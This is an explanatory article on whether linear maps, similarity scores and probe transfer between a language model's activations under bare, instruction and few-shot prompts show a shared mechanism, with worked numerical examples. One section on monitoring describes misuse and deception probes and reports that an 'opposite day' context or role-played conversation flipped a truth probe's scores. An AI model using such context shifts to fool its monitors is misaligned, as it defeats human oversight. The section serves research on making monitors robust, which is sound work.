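# Linear maps between a language model's activations under different prompts as evidence of a shared mechanism

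## Prompting conditions, activations and what "shared mechanism" can mean

A language model can do the same task in response to very different prompts, and researchers who study the inside of such models want to know whether it also does the task in the same way. Naming a country's capital is a convenient test case, because the answers are short and easy to check. A user can pose it in three ways:

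- as a bare query: `Japan:`
- as an instruction plus the query: `Map a country to its capital city. Japan:`
- as five demonstrations plus the query: `England: London; Korea: Seoul; Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt: Cairo; Japan:`

A capable model answers "Tokyo" to the last two prompts. Its answer to the bare query is less certain, because "Japan:" doesn't name the task and could equally call for a currency or a language. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with demonstrations. They inserted activations from the fuller prompts into the model's processing of the bare query to see whether they would supply the missing task.

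One way to compare two of these conditions is to record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, under each and fit a linear map from one set to the other. Whether a good fit shows that the model uses the same mechanism under both prompts depends on which activations are recorded and on what "same mechanism" means.

A few-shot prompt gives worked examples, or demonstrations, before the query, while a zero-shot prompt gives none. Papers differ on whether a zero-shot prompt can include an instruction. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reserves "0-shot" for a prompt with only the query and a separator, but *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) applies "zero-shot" to prompts that contain an instruction. The instruction supplies information that the bare query lacks, so a result for one kind of prompt may not hold for the other. *A Circuit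 for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to do a task specified by demonstrations in its prompt, without any update to its weights. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include learning from instructions.

### From the prompt to the next word

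Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, apart from some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

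h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a token's vector at any depth as its initial vector plus everything that attention heads and MLPs have added up to that point. This running vector is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes a prompt.

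After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In all three versions of the capital task, the final token is the colon after "Japan". Information about the answer must reach that position by the end of the last layer to affect the prediction, which is why comparisons between prompts usually use activations from that position.

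### The inference from a good fit

Let A and B be two kinds of prompt, such as the instruction and the five demonstrations. For each country x, let a(x) be the activation under A at a chosen layer and b(x) the activation under B. Researchers fit a matrix W and a constant vector c on some of the countries so that W·a(x) + c is close to b(x), then test the map on countries not used in the fitting.

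- P1. On held-out countries, W·a(x) + c predicts b(x) well.
- P2. If the model used different mechanisms under A and B, so simple a relation between the activations would be unlikely.
- Conclusion. The model does the task by the same mechanism under A and B.

P1 is a measurement, but the conclusion depends on P2, which is an assumption about how mechanisms appear in activations. Some researchers in cognitive science make a similar assumption when they expect processes that share a mechanism in humans to appear inside a model as a common direction, rotation or other transformation. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes this practice and warns that the chosen transformation is not guaranteed in advance to correspond to meaningful psychological structure.

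P2 does have some support. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove necessary and sufficient conditions for two models to implement the same algorithm, stated in terms of how well the models' activations transform linearly into each other. They also tested the idea on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against the counting ones.

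That score, however, measures how often a model lies closer to a variant of itself than to the other model, rather than how well a map fits. It therefore requires a set of variants with the same algorithm for comparison. A single map from a(x) to b(x) has no such comparison set, so an R-squared of 0.9 might result from two runs of one mechanism or from almost any two prompts about the same countries. Sun and Toneva's result supports a version of P2 that requires more than P1 provides, and it concerns pairs of models rather than pairs of prompts.

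### Five claims

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "the same mechanism" can mean anything from a similarity in stored information to an identical route from prompt to answer. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) adopts a strict definition from philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of entities (its parts) and activities (what the parts do). In a language model, the parts are components such as heads and MLPs, and the activities are the intermediate steps between prompt and answer. Two prompts share a mechanism in this full sense if the same components carry out the same steps under both. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four ways researchers use the word "mechanistic", the narrowest of which also requires a claim about causes. Weaker claims can be true when the full claim is false, and each needs its own evidence.

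1. *The same information is linearly readable in both conditions.* A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. Under claim 1, one probe can recover, for instance, the country's continent from a(x), and another can recover it from b(x). The claim is false if the probe works in one condition and, with as much training data, stays at chance in the other.

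2. *One set of activations is a linear function of the other.* This is what P1 reports. Cheng and Kriegeskorte state the general problem as a search for a single map, with the same parameters for every input, that carries the last-token activation under one prompt to the activation under the other. The claim is false if the map predicts held-out countries no better than the plain average of the condition-B activations does.

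3. *Later layers treat a mapped activation like a real one.* To test this, someone has to run the model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte start a run under prompt A, replace the activation at one layer and the last token with its mapped counterpart, and let the remaining layers finish. Such a replacement is an activation patch. For comparison they patch the real condition-B activation into the same place. The claim is false if the real activation moves the output to what B would give and the mapped one does not.

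4. *The same components produce the effect.* The heads and MLPs that cause the model to say "Tokyo" after the instruction also cause it to say "Tokyo" after the demonstrations. Evidence against the claim comes from disabling the components that matter under A and finding the answer under B intact.

5. *The model carries out the same intermediate steps.* For tasks like this one, Yang and colleagues propose two steps: some heads output a representation of the task, which decodes into words such as "cities", and other heads then retrieve the matching attribute of Japan. The claim is false if one condition lacks a step, or if an intermediate result from one condition, moved into the other, fails to have the effect that the common account predicts.

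Claim 2 implies much of claim 1. Suppose a probe with weights v reads a property from b(x) as v·b(x). If W·a(x) + c is close to b(x), then v·(W·a(x) + c) is a linear readout of the same property from a(x). This holds only if the map's errors are small along v, which a high overall score does not guarantee. Claim 1 does not similarly imply claim 2, because reading one property tells us little about thousands of other dimensions.

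Neither claim is about how the model uses its activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Claim 3 is about use, but the test of it is limited. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte patch the last token, the other positions keep their activations from prompt A, and later attention heads still read them. So even patching in the real activation from prompt B may not reproduce a full run under prompt B.

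Claim 4 depends on which components one counts. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their causal effect on the answer in order to build function vectors (vectors that make a model do a task when added to its activations). In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the top 20 heads for demonstrations were also among the top 20 for instructions. Yang and colleagues picked heads whose outputs decode into words for the task, and found that on average 73% of them were shared. Both results can be right because the two studies selected heads differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also cautions that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to clean functional roles, so overlap between two lists of heads doesn't establish that the shared heads do the same job in both cases.

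*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a causal test at this level. The model has to continue an abstract pattern, either ABA or ABB. With ten demonstrations it can infer which pattern applies, but given only the query it follows the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from ten-demonstration runs into query-only runs raised accuracy on ABA to 56%, while patching outputs from randomly chosen heads left it below 1%. This is good evidence that those 16 heads carry the rule when demonstrations are present, but it does not show whether they would also carry it if an instruction stated the rule instead.

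Claim 5 has to be tied to a particular part of the computation. An instruction states the task, whereas demonstrations leave the model to infer it, so Yang and colleagues expect the early phase of task detection to differ. The two prompts could still converge on the same retrieval step. "Same steps" may therefore be true only from the middle layers onward.

### Why a linear fit does not reach components or steps

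The simplest reason why claim 2 does not entail claim 4 is that an activation in the residual stream is a sum, and different terms can give the same sum, just as 12 can be 7 + 5 or 9 + 3. Even if a(x) and b(x) were identical for every country, so that W was the identity matrix and the fit perfect, one set of heads could have produced the vector under the instruction and another set under the demonstrations. The regression uses only the totals at one layer, which leaves out the order of the steps that produced them and everything that happens afterwards.

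Both prompts also contain the word "Japan", so both activations are likely to carry information about Japan, whether or not the model is naming a capital in either. A map can use this shared information to fit well even when the two computations are quite different.

An experiment by Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, bears on claim 5. It used questions about cycles, such as which weekday comes two days after another. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the activations for weekdays, months, musical notes and four other families each lay roughly on a circle. For each family, the researchers found a small set of MLP neurons sufficient for the task. They then silenced one family's neurons while the model worked on another family's questions, and substituted activity from the first family. Activity from the matching shift, such as two steps forward,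 restored far more of what the model had lost than activity from a different shift. The difference was 0.65 of the loss, averaged over 42 ordered pairs of families. The circular arrangement was present in both cases, but the operation differed. A linear map would not reveal that difference, because on an ideal circle the answers to "one day later" and "two days later" differ by a fixed rotation, which is itself linear.

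In the same experiment, the neuron sets for different families hardly overlapped, with a median of 12% of the combined neurons in common, yet activity from one could substitute for activity from the other. So one of claims 4 and 5 can hold without the other, and although the list has a "rising strength", a later claim doesn't always entail the earlier ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within a single task. They had five small models copy a token from earlier in the prompt, varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits, meaning sparse networks of components and connections that suffice for the task. The circuits looked different for rare and frequent tokens. But connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of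 circuit performance. The tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so the result was not simply due to insensitivity.

The same head can also produce different outputs under different prompts. In Yang and colleagues' work, one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities" for the capital task and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. A list of active heads would include this head for both tasks.

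### What depends on the answer

The practical effect of changing prompts is clearest in monitoring. A probe on a model's activations can detect misuse with little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitors Google now runs on its Gemini models. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. For probes that detect deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of instruction prompt used in training.

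A change of context can even reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers when each question was asked on its own. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They then refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training set, but a role-played conversation about the model's consciousness still flipped the scores for answers to questions on that topic. The scores for answers to general science questions stayed roughly the same.

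Monitoring requires only that the same probe, with its weights and threshold unchanged, detects the property under both kinds of prompt. This is a stricter form of claim 1, but it does not require a shared mechanism in the full sense. Removing a behaviour by disabling heads requires claim 4, because heads identified using demonstrations may be the wrong ones to disable when a user gives an instruction instead.

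## Pairing activations and fitting a map between them

To test claim 2, that one set of activations is a linear function of the other, a researcher first pairs the activations a(x) and b(x) for the same query x under conditions A and B. The meaning of a good fit depends on how the researcher chose these pairs as well as on the map.

### Choosing the pairs

The query must be the same text in both prompts, as "Japan:" is in the capital task. A country that appears among the demonstrations can't serve as a query, because the prompt would already contain its answer. The researcher can use the same five demonstrations for every query, but then the map describes only the effect of those five. If each query gets its own random five instead, b(x) varies in ways that a(x) can't predict, and the fit score falls even where the mechanism is the same.

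Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, fitted maps from a model's activations on a bare query to its activations on the same query after about 30 demonstrations. They wanted the model to benefit from the demonstrations without having to read them each time. The eight tasks were all text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They fitted a new map for each set of demonstrations and averaged the results over five sets.

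Activations usually come from the last token, so both prompts should end in the same one. Otherwise the map also has to account for the difference between, for example, a colon and a line break. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* puts a tab between each input and its answer, so its bare queries and few-shot prompts both end in a tab. Earlier positions can also work if they correspond between the two prompts. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) has models track walks through a graph and compares activations at the same nodes of the query walk with and without demonstrations.

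The activations should normally come from the same layer in both conditions, and the two ends of the model are poor choices. Before the first layer, the vector at the colon is identical for every country, so there is no variation to predict. After the last layer, the vector determines the scores for the next token. Two prompts that both lead to "Tokyo" will therefore have similar activations there, at least in the directions that affect the answer, however the model computed it. Kwon and colleagues used the final layer, which suits their aim of reproducing the output but makes their fits weak evidence about mechanism. A researcher who tries every layer should either report all the results or choose a layer without looking at the test data.

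The number of queries matters because activations have so many dimensions. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) states that a linear map can carry every a(x) to its b(x) without error if and only if, whenever a weighted sum of the a(x) is zero, the same weighted sum of the b(x) is also zero. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" among the a(x), it must also do so among the b(x). The vectors for about 200 countries in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B will usually have no such relations. The condition then holds automatically, and some linear map fits the training countries perfectly even if the two sets of activations are unrelated.

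This is why researchers penalise large maps and score them on held-out queries. With a penalty, a map can be useful even with far fewer queries than dimensions. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon and colleagues' maps averaged 72.2% accuracy when fitted on 64 queries, 74.7% on 128 and 75.2% on 256.

### Keeping only correct answers

Some researchers discard the queries that the model gets wrong. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), for instance, focuses on few-shot sequences in which the model answered correctly. This makes sense because a model that answers "Japan:" with "yen" isn't naming capitals, so that run has no capital-naming mechanism to compare.

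The filter biases the result, however, because it selects on the outcome. If a(x) and b(x) both lead to the right answer, both probably contain that answer by the later layers, and a map can score well by transferring only the answer. The filter also removes obscure countries, for which the two prompts may well work differently. The bias is likely to be worst when condition A is the bare query, because the only countries left may be those whose names alone are enough for the model to produce the capital, so demonstrations add little.

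It is safer to fit the map on all queries, then report the held-out score separately for queries the model answers correctly under both prompts and for the rest. If the score is high only in the first group, the map is probably tracking the answer.

### Splitting by query and by task

The test set must contain different queries from the training set. If Japan appears in training with one set of demonstrations and in testing with another, the map may have memorised Japan. The averages, the penalty and any other settings must also come from the training set alone.

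A split by task is more demanding. The researcher might fit a map on capitals and currencies and test it on official languages. A map fitted on capitals alone can learn where information about capitals is located in the activations under each prompt. If a map also works on a task it wasn't fitted on, it has captured something more general about how instructions and demonstrations differ. The same country, such as Japan, could appear in all three tasks, so the strictest split holds out countries as well as the task.

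### The classes of map

Let ā and b̄ be the average activations over the training queries, and write a′ = a(x) − ā and b′ = b(x) − b̄. Every linear map in this section predicts

b(x) ≈ b̄ + W·a′,

which is the earlier W·a(x) + c with c = b̄ − W·ā. The classes differ in which matrices W they allow. Fitting means choosing W to minimise the squared error, summed over training queries. The solutions use two matrices: S = Σ b′a′ᵀ, the cross-covariance between the conditions, and K = Σ a′a′ᵀ, the covariance within condition A (both up to a constant factor).

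| Map | Allowed W | Solution | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | identity | only ā and b̄ to estimate | every difference between two queries |
| Orthogonal Procrustes with scaling | s·Q, with Q a rotation or reflection | S = UΣVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ, s = (sum of singular values) / Σ‖a′‖² | angles and relative distances |
| Procrustes with per-axis scaling | D·Q, with D diagonal | with z = Q·a′, each dⱼ = Σ zⱼb′ⱼ / Σ zⱼ² | which direction in A goes with which axis in B |
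| Ridge regression | any matrix | W = S(K + λI)⁻¹ | straight lines, midpoints, analogies |
| Reduced-rank regression | any matrix of rank r or less | fit W, then keep the top r directions of its predictions | the same, but only within r directions |
| Small neural network | W·a′ replaced by a nonlinear function | gradient descent | none of these in general |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte use this ladder, without the reduced-rank map, to compare instructions.

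A mean shift adds the same vector, b̄ − ā, to every activation. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* calls the average difference between few-shot and zero-shot activations a "Shot Vector". In its experiments, the Shot Vector was nearly orthogonal to the better-known "task vector", which is the few-shot activation itself, taken just before the answer.

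Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set of points closest to another. The singular value decomposition splits S into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection), and removing the stretch gives Q. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) credits the method to Schönemann (1966) and uses it to align activations for other languages with the matching English ones. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that Procrustes needs known pairs of vectors with the same number of dimensions, which can rule it out for two different models. Activations from one model under two prompts meet both conditions.

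Per-axis scaling keeps this Q and then stretches each coordinate separately with a diagonal matrix D. The method doesn't optimize Q and D together, so it may not find the best map of this form. The result also depends on the coordinate axes in which the model stores condition B's activations.

Ridge regression allows any matrix but adds λ times the sum of its squared entries to the error. This penalty makes the problem solvable when there are fewer queries than dimensions. It also pulls the predictions towards a default that depends on the regression's setup. With the formula in the table, a very large λ shrinks W to zero, so the map predicts the average b̄ for every query. Kwon and colleagues instead predicted the difference b(x) − a(x), so a very large λ leaves a(x) unchanged. They set λ to 5, and values of 1 and 10 gave the same accuracy.

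Reduced-rank regression instead limits how many independent directions the map can use. A full matrix for Llama-3.1-8B has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-10 matrix has about 82,000 free parameters. To fit a rank-r map without a penalty, the researcher fits an ordinary regression, finds the r directions along which its predictions vary most, and projects the predictions onto them. Low-rank maps also appear in work on "lenses", which translate a model's intermediate activations into scores for words. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), their advantage in that work is that they use fewer computing resources. In a comparison of prompts, a good fit at low rank would show that activations under condition A predict most of the variation in those under B through a few directions, which the researcher could then examine one by one.

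The small neural network can detect nonlinear relations that the linear maps miss. Cheng and Kriegeskorte use one with a single hidden layer of 512 units. If it predicts held-out activations much better than ridge regression does, the relation between the conditions is partly nonlinear. The relation may still be nonlinear if the network does no better, since a larger network or more data might have revealed this.

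### A worked example with four points

Suppose the model's activations have two dimensions and there are four queries. Their activations under A are (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and under B they are (3,1), (1,0), (3,−1) and (5,0).

| Map | Predictions for B | Squared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1) | 5 + 2 + 17 + 26 | 50 |
| Shift | (4,0), (3,1), (2,0), (3,−1) | 2 + 5 + 2 + 5 | 14 |
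| Shift, rotation and scale | (3,1.5), (1.5,0), (3,−1.5), (4.5,0) | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 |
| Affine | (3,1), (1,0), (3,−1), (5,0) | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The shift adds (3,0) to each point, because the average is (0,0) under A and (3,0) under B. Its error of 14 is still poor, because guessing (3,0) for all four queries without using A would give an error of 10.

*Rotation and scale.* Subtracting B's average from its points leaves (0,1), (−2,0), (0,−1), (2,0). Multiplying each centred B vector by the transpose of its paired A vector and adding up the products gives S, with rows (0, −4) and (2, 0). Its singular values are 4 and 2. Replacing both with 1 gives Q, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The squared lengths of the A points add up to 4, so the best scale is (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5. This scale is a compromise that misses every point by 0.5, because B is twice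 as wide as A in one direction and the same size in the other.

For the affine map, K is twice the identity matrix, so with no penalty W = S/2, with rows (0, −2) and (1, 0). The full map sends (x, y) to (3 − 2y, x), which fits all four points exactly.

Per-axis scaling would also have reached zero error, with factors of 2 and 1, but only because the stretch lies along a coordinate axis. If B were turned by 45 degrees, the best factor on both axes would be 1.5 and the error would stay at 1, while the affine map would still fit exactly. The best rank-one map gives an error of 2 because it reproduces only the wider direction. Ridge regression with λ = 1 shrinks the affine map by a third and gives an error of 10/9, slightly worse than Procrustes. So allowing more maps doesn't always lower the error when the fit includes a penalty.

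### What more freedom costs

If a shift alone predicts held-out activations, then the activations for France and Japan differ by the same vector under both prompts. This strong similarity would be surprising if the model organised the countries independently under each prompt. A good fit from Procrustes still means that countries close together under A are close together under B. A good fit from an affine map implies much less similarity, because the map can shrink the largest differences in A to almost nothing and magnify tiny ones.

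*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows the trade-off on activations from separate models for different languages. The mean squared error was 2.258 with no map, 0.689 with a rotation, 0.456 with a small neural network and 0.439 with an affine map. But the rotation was best at matching items. The activation closest to the one it mapped was the correct counterpart in 88.7% of cases, probably because a rotation preserves angles, while the more flexible maps change them to reduce error.

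If the map can be any function, a perfect fit is not evidence of a shared mechanism. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies a related kind of map, from a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm the network might implement. It proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any network with any algorithm. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. The learned maps also worked on unseen data, so held-out testing alone didn't reveal the problem.

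Kwon and colleagues compared maps in a more practical case. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 63.5% with the bare query and 82.7% with the real demonstrations. Adding a constant vector to the bare query's final-layer activation reduced accuracy to 55.7%, whereas applying a linear map raised it to 75.2% and a two-layer network raised it to 77.7%. The effect of demonstrations at that layer therefore varies with the query, and a linear map captures much of it. But the map was trained to predict final-layer activations that contain the model's few-shot answers, so fitting it is close to training a linear classifier on those answers. Its success shows that the bare-query activations contain information about the right label (claim 1), but not that the model would reach the label by the same steps.

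The strongest evidence that a model uses the same mechanism under two prompts is a good match between the activations with no map at all. Even a rotation needs explaining, because the next layer's weights are the same under both prompts. If b(x) is a rotated copy of a(x), those weights receive different inputs and may produce different outputs. There is a better argument for allowing more flexible maps when comparing two networks, since their weights can differ. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, any invertible linear change to one layer's activations can be undone by changing the next layer's weights, leaving the network's output the same. Two networks could therefore differ by such a change and still work identically.

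Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer another defence of linear maps in *Contravariance Theory*. They prove that if two networks match up to an affine map at two adjacent layers, the individual units the task needs must match too. For every unit to match, the task must be hard enough to need them all. The theorem gives only limited support to a linear fit between prompts, because it is about pairs of networks and because naming a capital is unlikely to need every unit in a large language model.

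### CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance

Many papers report a similarity score instead of a fitted map. *Procrustes distance* is the error that remains after the best rotation or reflection, without scaling, expressed as a distance:

distance = √(minimum over Q of Σ‖b′ − Q·a′‖²).

In the four-point example, this is √2. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), in its common linear form, involves no fitting. Let K_A be the matrix K from above and K_B the same matrix for condition B. Then

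CKA = ‖S‖² / (‖K_A‖·‖K_B‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when pairs of queries with a large dot product under A also have a large dot product under B. Rotating or uniformly scaling either set leaves it unchanged. For the four points it is 20/(√8·√68), or about 0.86.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the A dimensions and a weighted sum of the B dimensions that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The results are often summarized by the average squared correlation. Any invertible linear change to either side leaves the correlations unchanged. In the example, both correlations are 1 because an affine map fits exactly.

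All these scores use the cross-covariance S, and they differ mainly in how they treat variance. Procrustes adds up the singular values of S, and CKA adds up their squares. Regression first equalises the variance of all directions in A, and CCA does this for both conditions. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets both CKA and CCA as measuring how well the best linear readouts from the two sets agree, averaged over many possible targets. CKA corresponds to a penalty on large readout weights, and CCA to a penalty on large outputs. Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, forces the readouts to be close on average. The readouts can also be close on average when the Procrustes distance is large, if the differences are spread over many dimensions.

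All three scores subtract the averages first, so they ignore any shift that changing the prompt applies equally to every query. CKA also gives little weight to directions with low variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a component's effect on CKA grows with the square of its variance, while its effect on a Procrustes-type score grows linearly. A small but decisive signal about the task could therefore differ between prompts without changing CKA much. Noise causes the opposite error. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations.

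CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so a direction with almost no variation counts as much as the one with the most. It also fails on small samples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with CCA's invariance is the same for all full-rank sets of activations when there are at least as many dimensions as items, as is usual with language models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes two remedies, adding a ridge penalty and keeping only the main directions of variation before running CCA.

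CKA and regression can also understate similarity when a model packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that two systems with exactly the same features can then get low scores because they pack them differently. In some simulations, such pairs scored lower than pairs that shared only some of their features. Their calculation assumes that the two packings are independent, which is less plausible for two prompts than for two networks because the same weights produce the activations under both prompts.

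The different treatment of variance explains how ridge regression can predict almost perfectly while CKA is near zero, as a small example shows. Suppose p and q are two uncorrelated features of a country, each with variance 1, and let

a = (10p, q) and b = (p, 10q).

A linear map that divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 turns a into b exactly. With 1,000 queries and λ = 1, ridge regression finds this map to within about 0.1%. Both canonical correlations are 1, but CKA is 200/10,001, or 0.02, and Procrustes with scaling explains only 4% of the variation in b. The countries differ almost entirely in p under A and almost entirely in q under B, so two countries that are close together in one condition can be far apart in the other. The regression score is high because both features are present under both prompts, and CKA is low because their relative sizes are reversed.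 If later layers respond mainly to whichever feature is larger, the reversal could change what the model does next.

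## Training a linear probe in one condition and testing it in another

A full map has to predict thousands of dimensions, many of which may be irrelevant to the task. A linear probe deals with one property at a time, such as whether a country is in Asia, so it needs fewer queries and its failures are easier to interpret. Let condition A be the bare query and condition B the prompt with five demonstrations. The comparison takes four steps:

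1. On the training countries, find weights v and a constant t that make v·b(x) + t positive for countries in Asia and negative for the rest.
2. Apply v and t unchanged to the bare-query activations a(x) of held-out countries.
3. Replace a(x) with a(x) − ā + b̄, which gives both conditions the same average, and apply the probe again. This is recentring.
4. Train a new probe on a(x), with the same training countries and settings.

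Accuracy depends on the probe's direction v and on its threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the probe ranks the items. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Asian country scores higher than a randomly chosen non-Asian country, so 0.5 is chance.

| Unchanged probe | Recentred probe | Retrained probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
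| works | works | works | the same direction and threshold separate the classes under both prompts |
| fails | works | works | the direction is the same, but the change of prompt shifts the scores |
| fails | fails | works | the property is readable under both prompts, but along different directions |
| fails | fails | fails | there is no evidence that the property is linearly readable under A |

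Even with the result in the last row, the information may be present at another layer or token, or a linear probe may need more examples to find it. Failed transfer on its own is even weaker evidence that the information is missing. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and trained probes to identify which one. In networks with random weights, the unchanged probes scored 21–29% on new numbered text, against a chance level of 11%. Their scores fell to chance when the researchers removed the numbering, which also shortened the text. The researchers caution that the location might still have been recoverable.

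An AUROC well below 0.5 means the direction still separates the classes but with its sign reversed, as happened in Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" conversations.

### What a perfect map already implies

If a linear map fits exactly, every linear probe on B has an exact counterpart on A:

v·b(x) + t = (Wᵀv)·a(x) + (v·c + t).

The counterpart has weights Wᵀv and a new constant, and it gives every country the same score as the original. If the map is perfect, finding that a retrained probe is equally accurate adds no information. A retrained probe might still be less accurate, because training on limited data or with a penalty on large weights may not find the counterpart.

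The unchanged probe can fail even when the map is perfect. In the four-point example, the affine map sends (x, y) under A to (3 − 2y, x) under B. A probe that reads the first coordinate under B gives the four queries scores of 3, 1, 3 and 5. Under A the first coordinates are 1, 0, −1 and 0, which are uncorrelated with those scores. The counterpart has weights (0, −2) and constant 3, so it reads the second coordinate and recovers the scores exactly, as does a probe retrained under A.

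If the activations vary in every direction, the unchanged probe preserves the exact ranking only when Wᵀv is a positive multiple of v. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that the same direction encodes the property under both prompts. This is like finding that two sets of activations match without a map, but for a single property.

When the map is imperfect, probe transfer depends on the error along v, which an overall fit score can hide. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance for statements like "The city of Paris is in France", but only 1% for sums like "37 + 15 = 52". A map that explained 95% of the variance could miss the direction for sums entirely. This may partly explain why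 *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which used Procrustes maps to transfer probes between models, concludes that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer.

### How a shift can ruin the threshold

Suppose the Asia probe has a threshold of zero, and moving from the demonstrations to the bare query lowers every country's score by 5.

| Country | In Asia? | Score under B | Score under A | After recentring |
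|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | yes | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| India | yes | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Nepal | yes | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Chile | no | −2 | −7 | −2 |
| France | no | −3 | −8 | −3 |
| Ghana | no | −4 | −9 | −4 |

Under B the probe classifies all six countries correctly. Under A it classifies every country as outside Asia, so its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. Yet each Asian country still scores above every non-Asian one, so the AUROC is 1 in both conditions. The average score is 0 under B and −5 under A, so recentring adds 5 to each score under A, and the probe again classifies all six correctly.

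Adding worked examples to a prompt can cause such a shift. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measured the margin between a model's scores for two possible answers, on the same items with and without four worked examples. Apart from rescaling, this margin is a fixed linear readout of the final activation, so it resembles a probe that stays the same across prompts. The examples moved the threshold by 4.6 standard deviations but largely preserved the ranking of the items, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Subtracting the median margin worked exactly as well as fitting the threshold on labelled items. However, a threshold fitted for one phrasing of the prompt only partly suited other phrasings.

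Recentring assumes that both sets contain the same mix of classes. Pairing the queries guarantees this in an experiment, but the mix can change when a monitor is in use. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough to answer. When the proportion of positive cases changed, the old threshold labelled almost everything "ready". Choosing a new threshold from eight labelled videos closed 93% of the gap to the best possible threshold.

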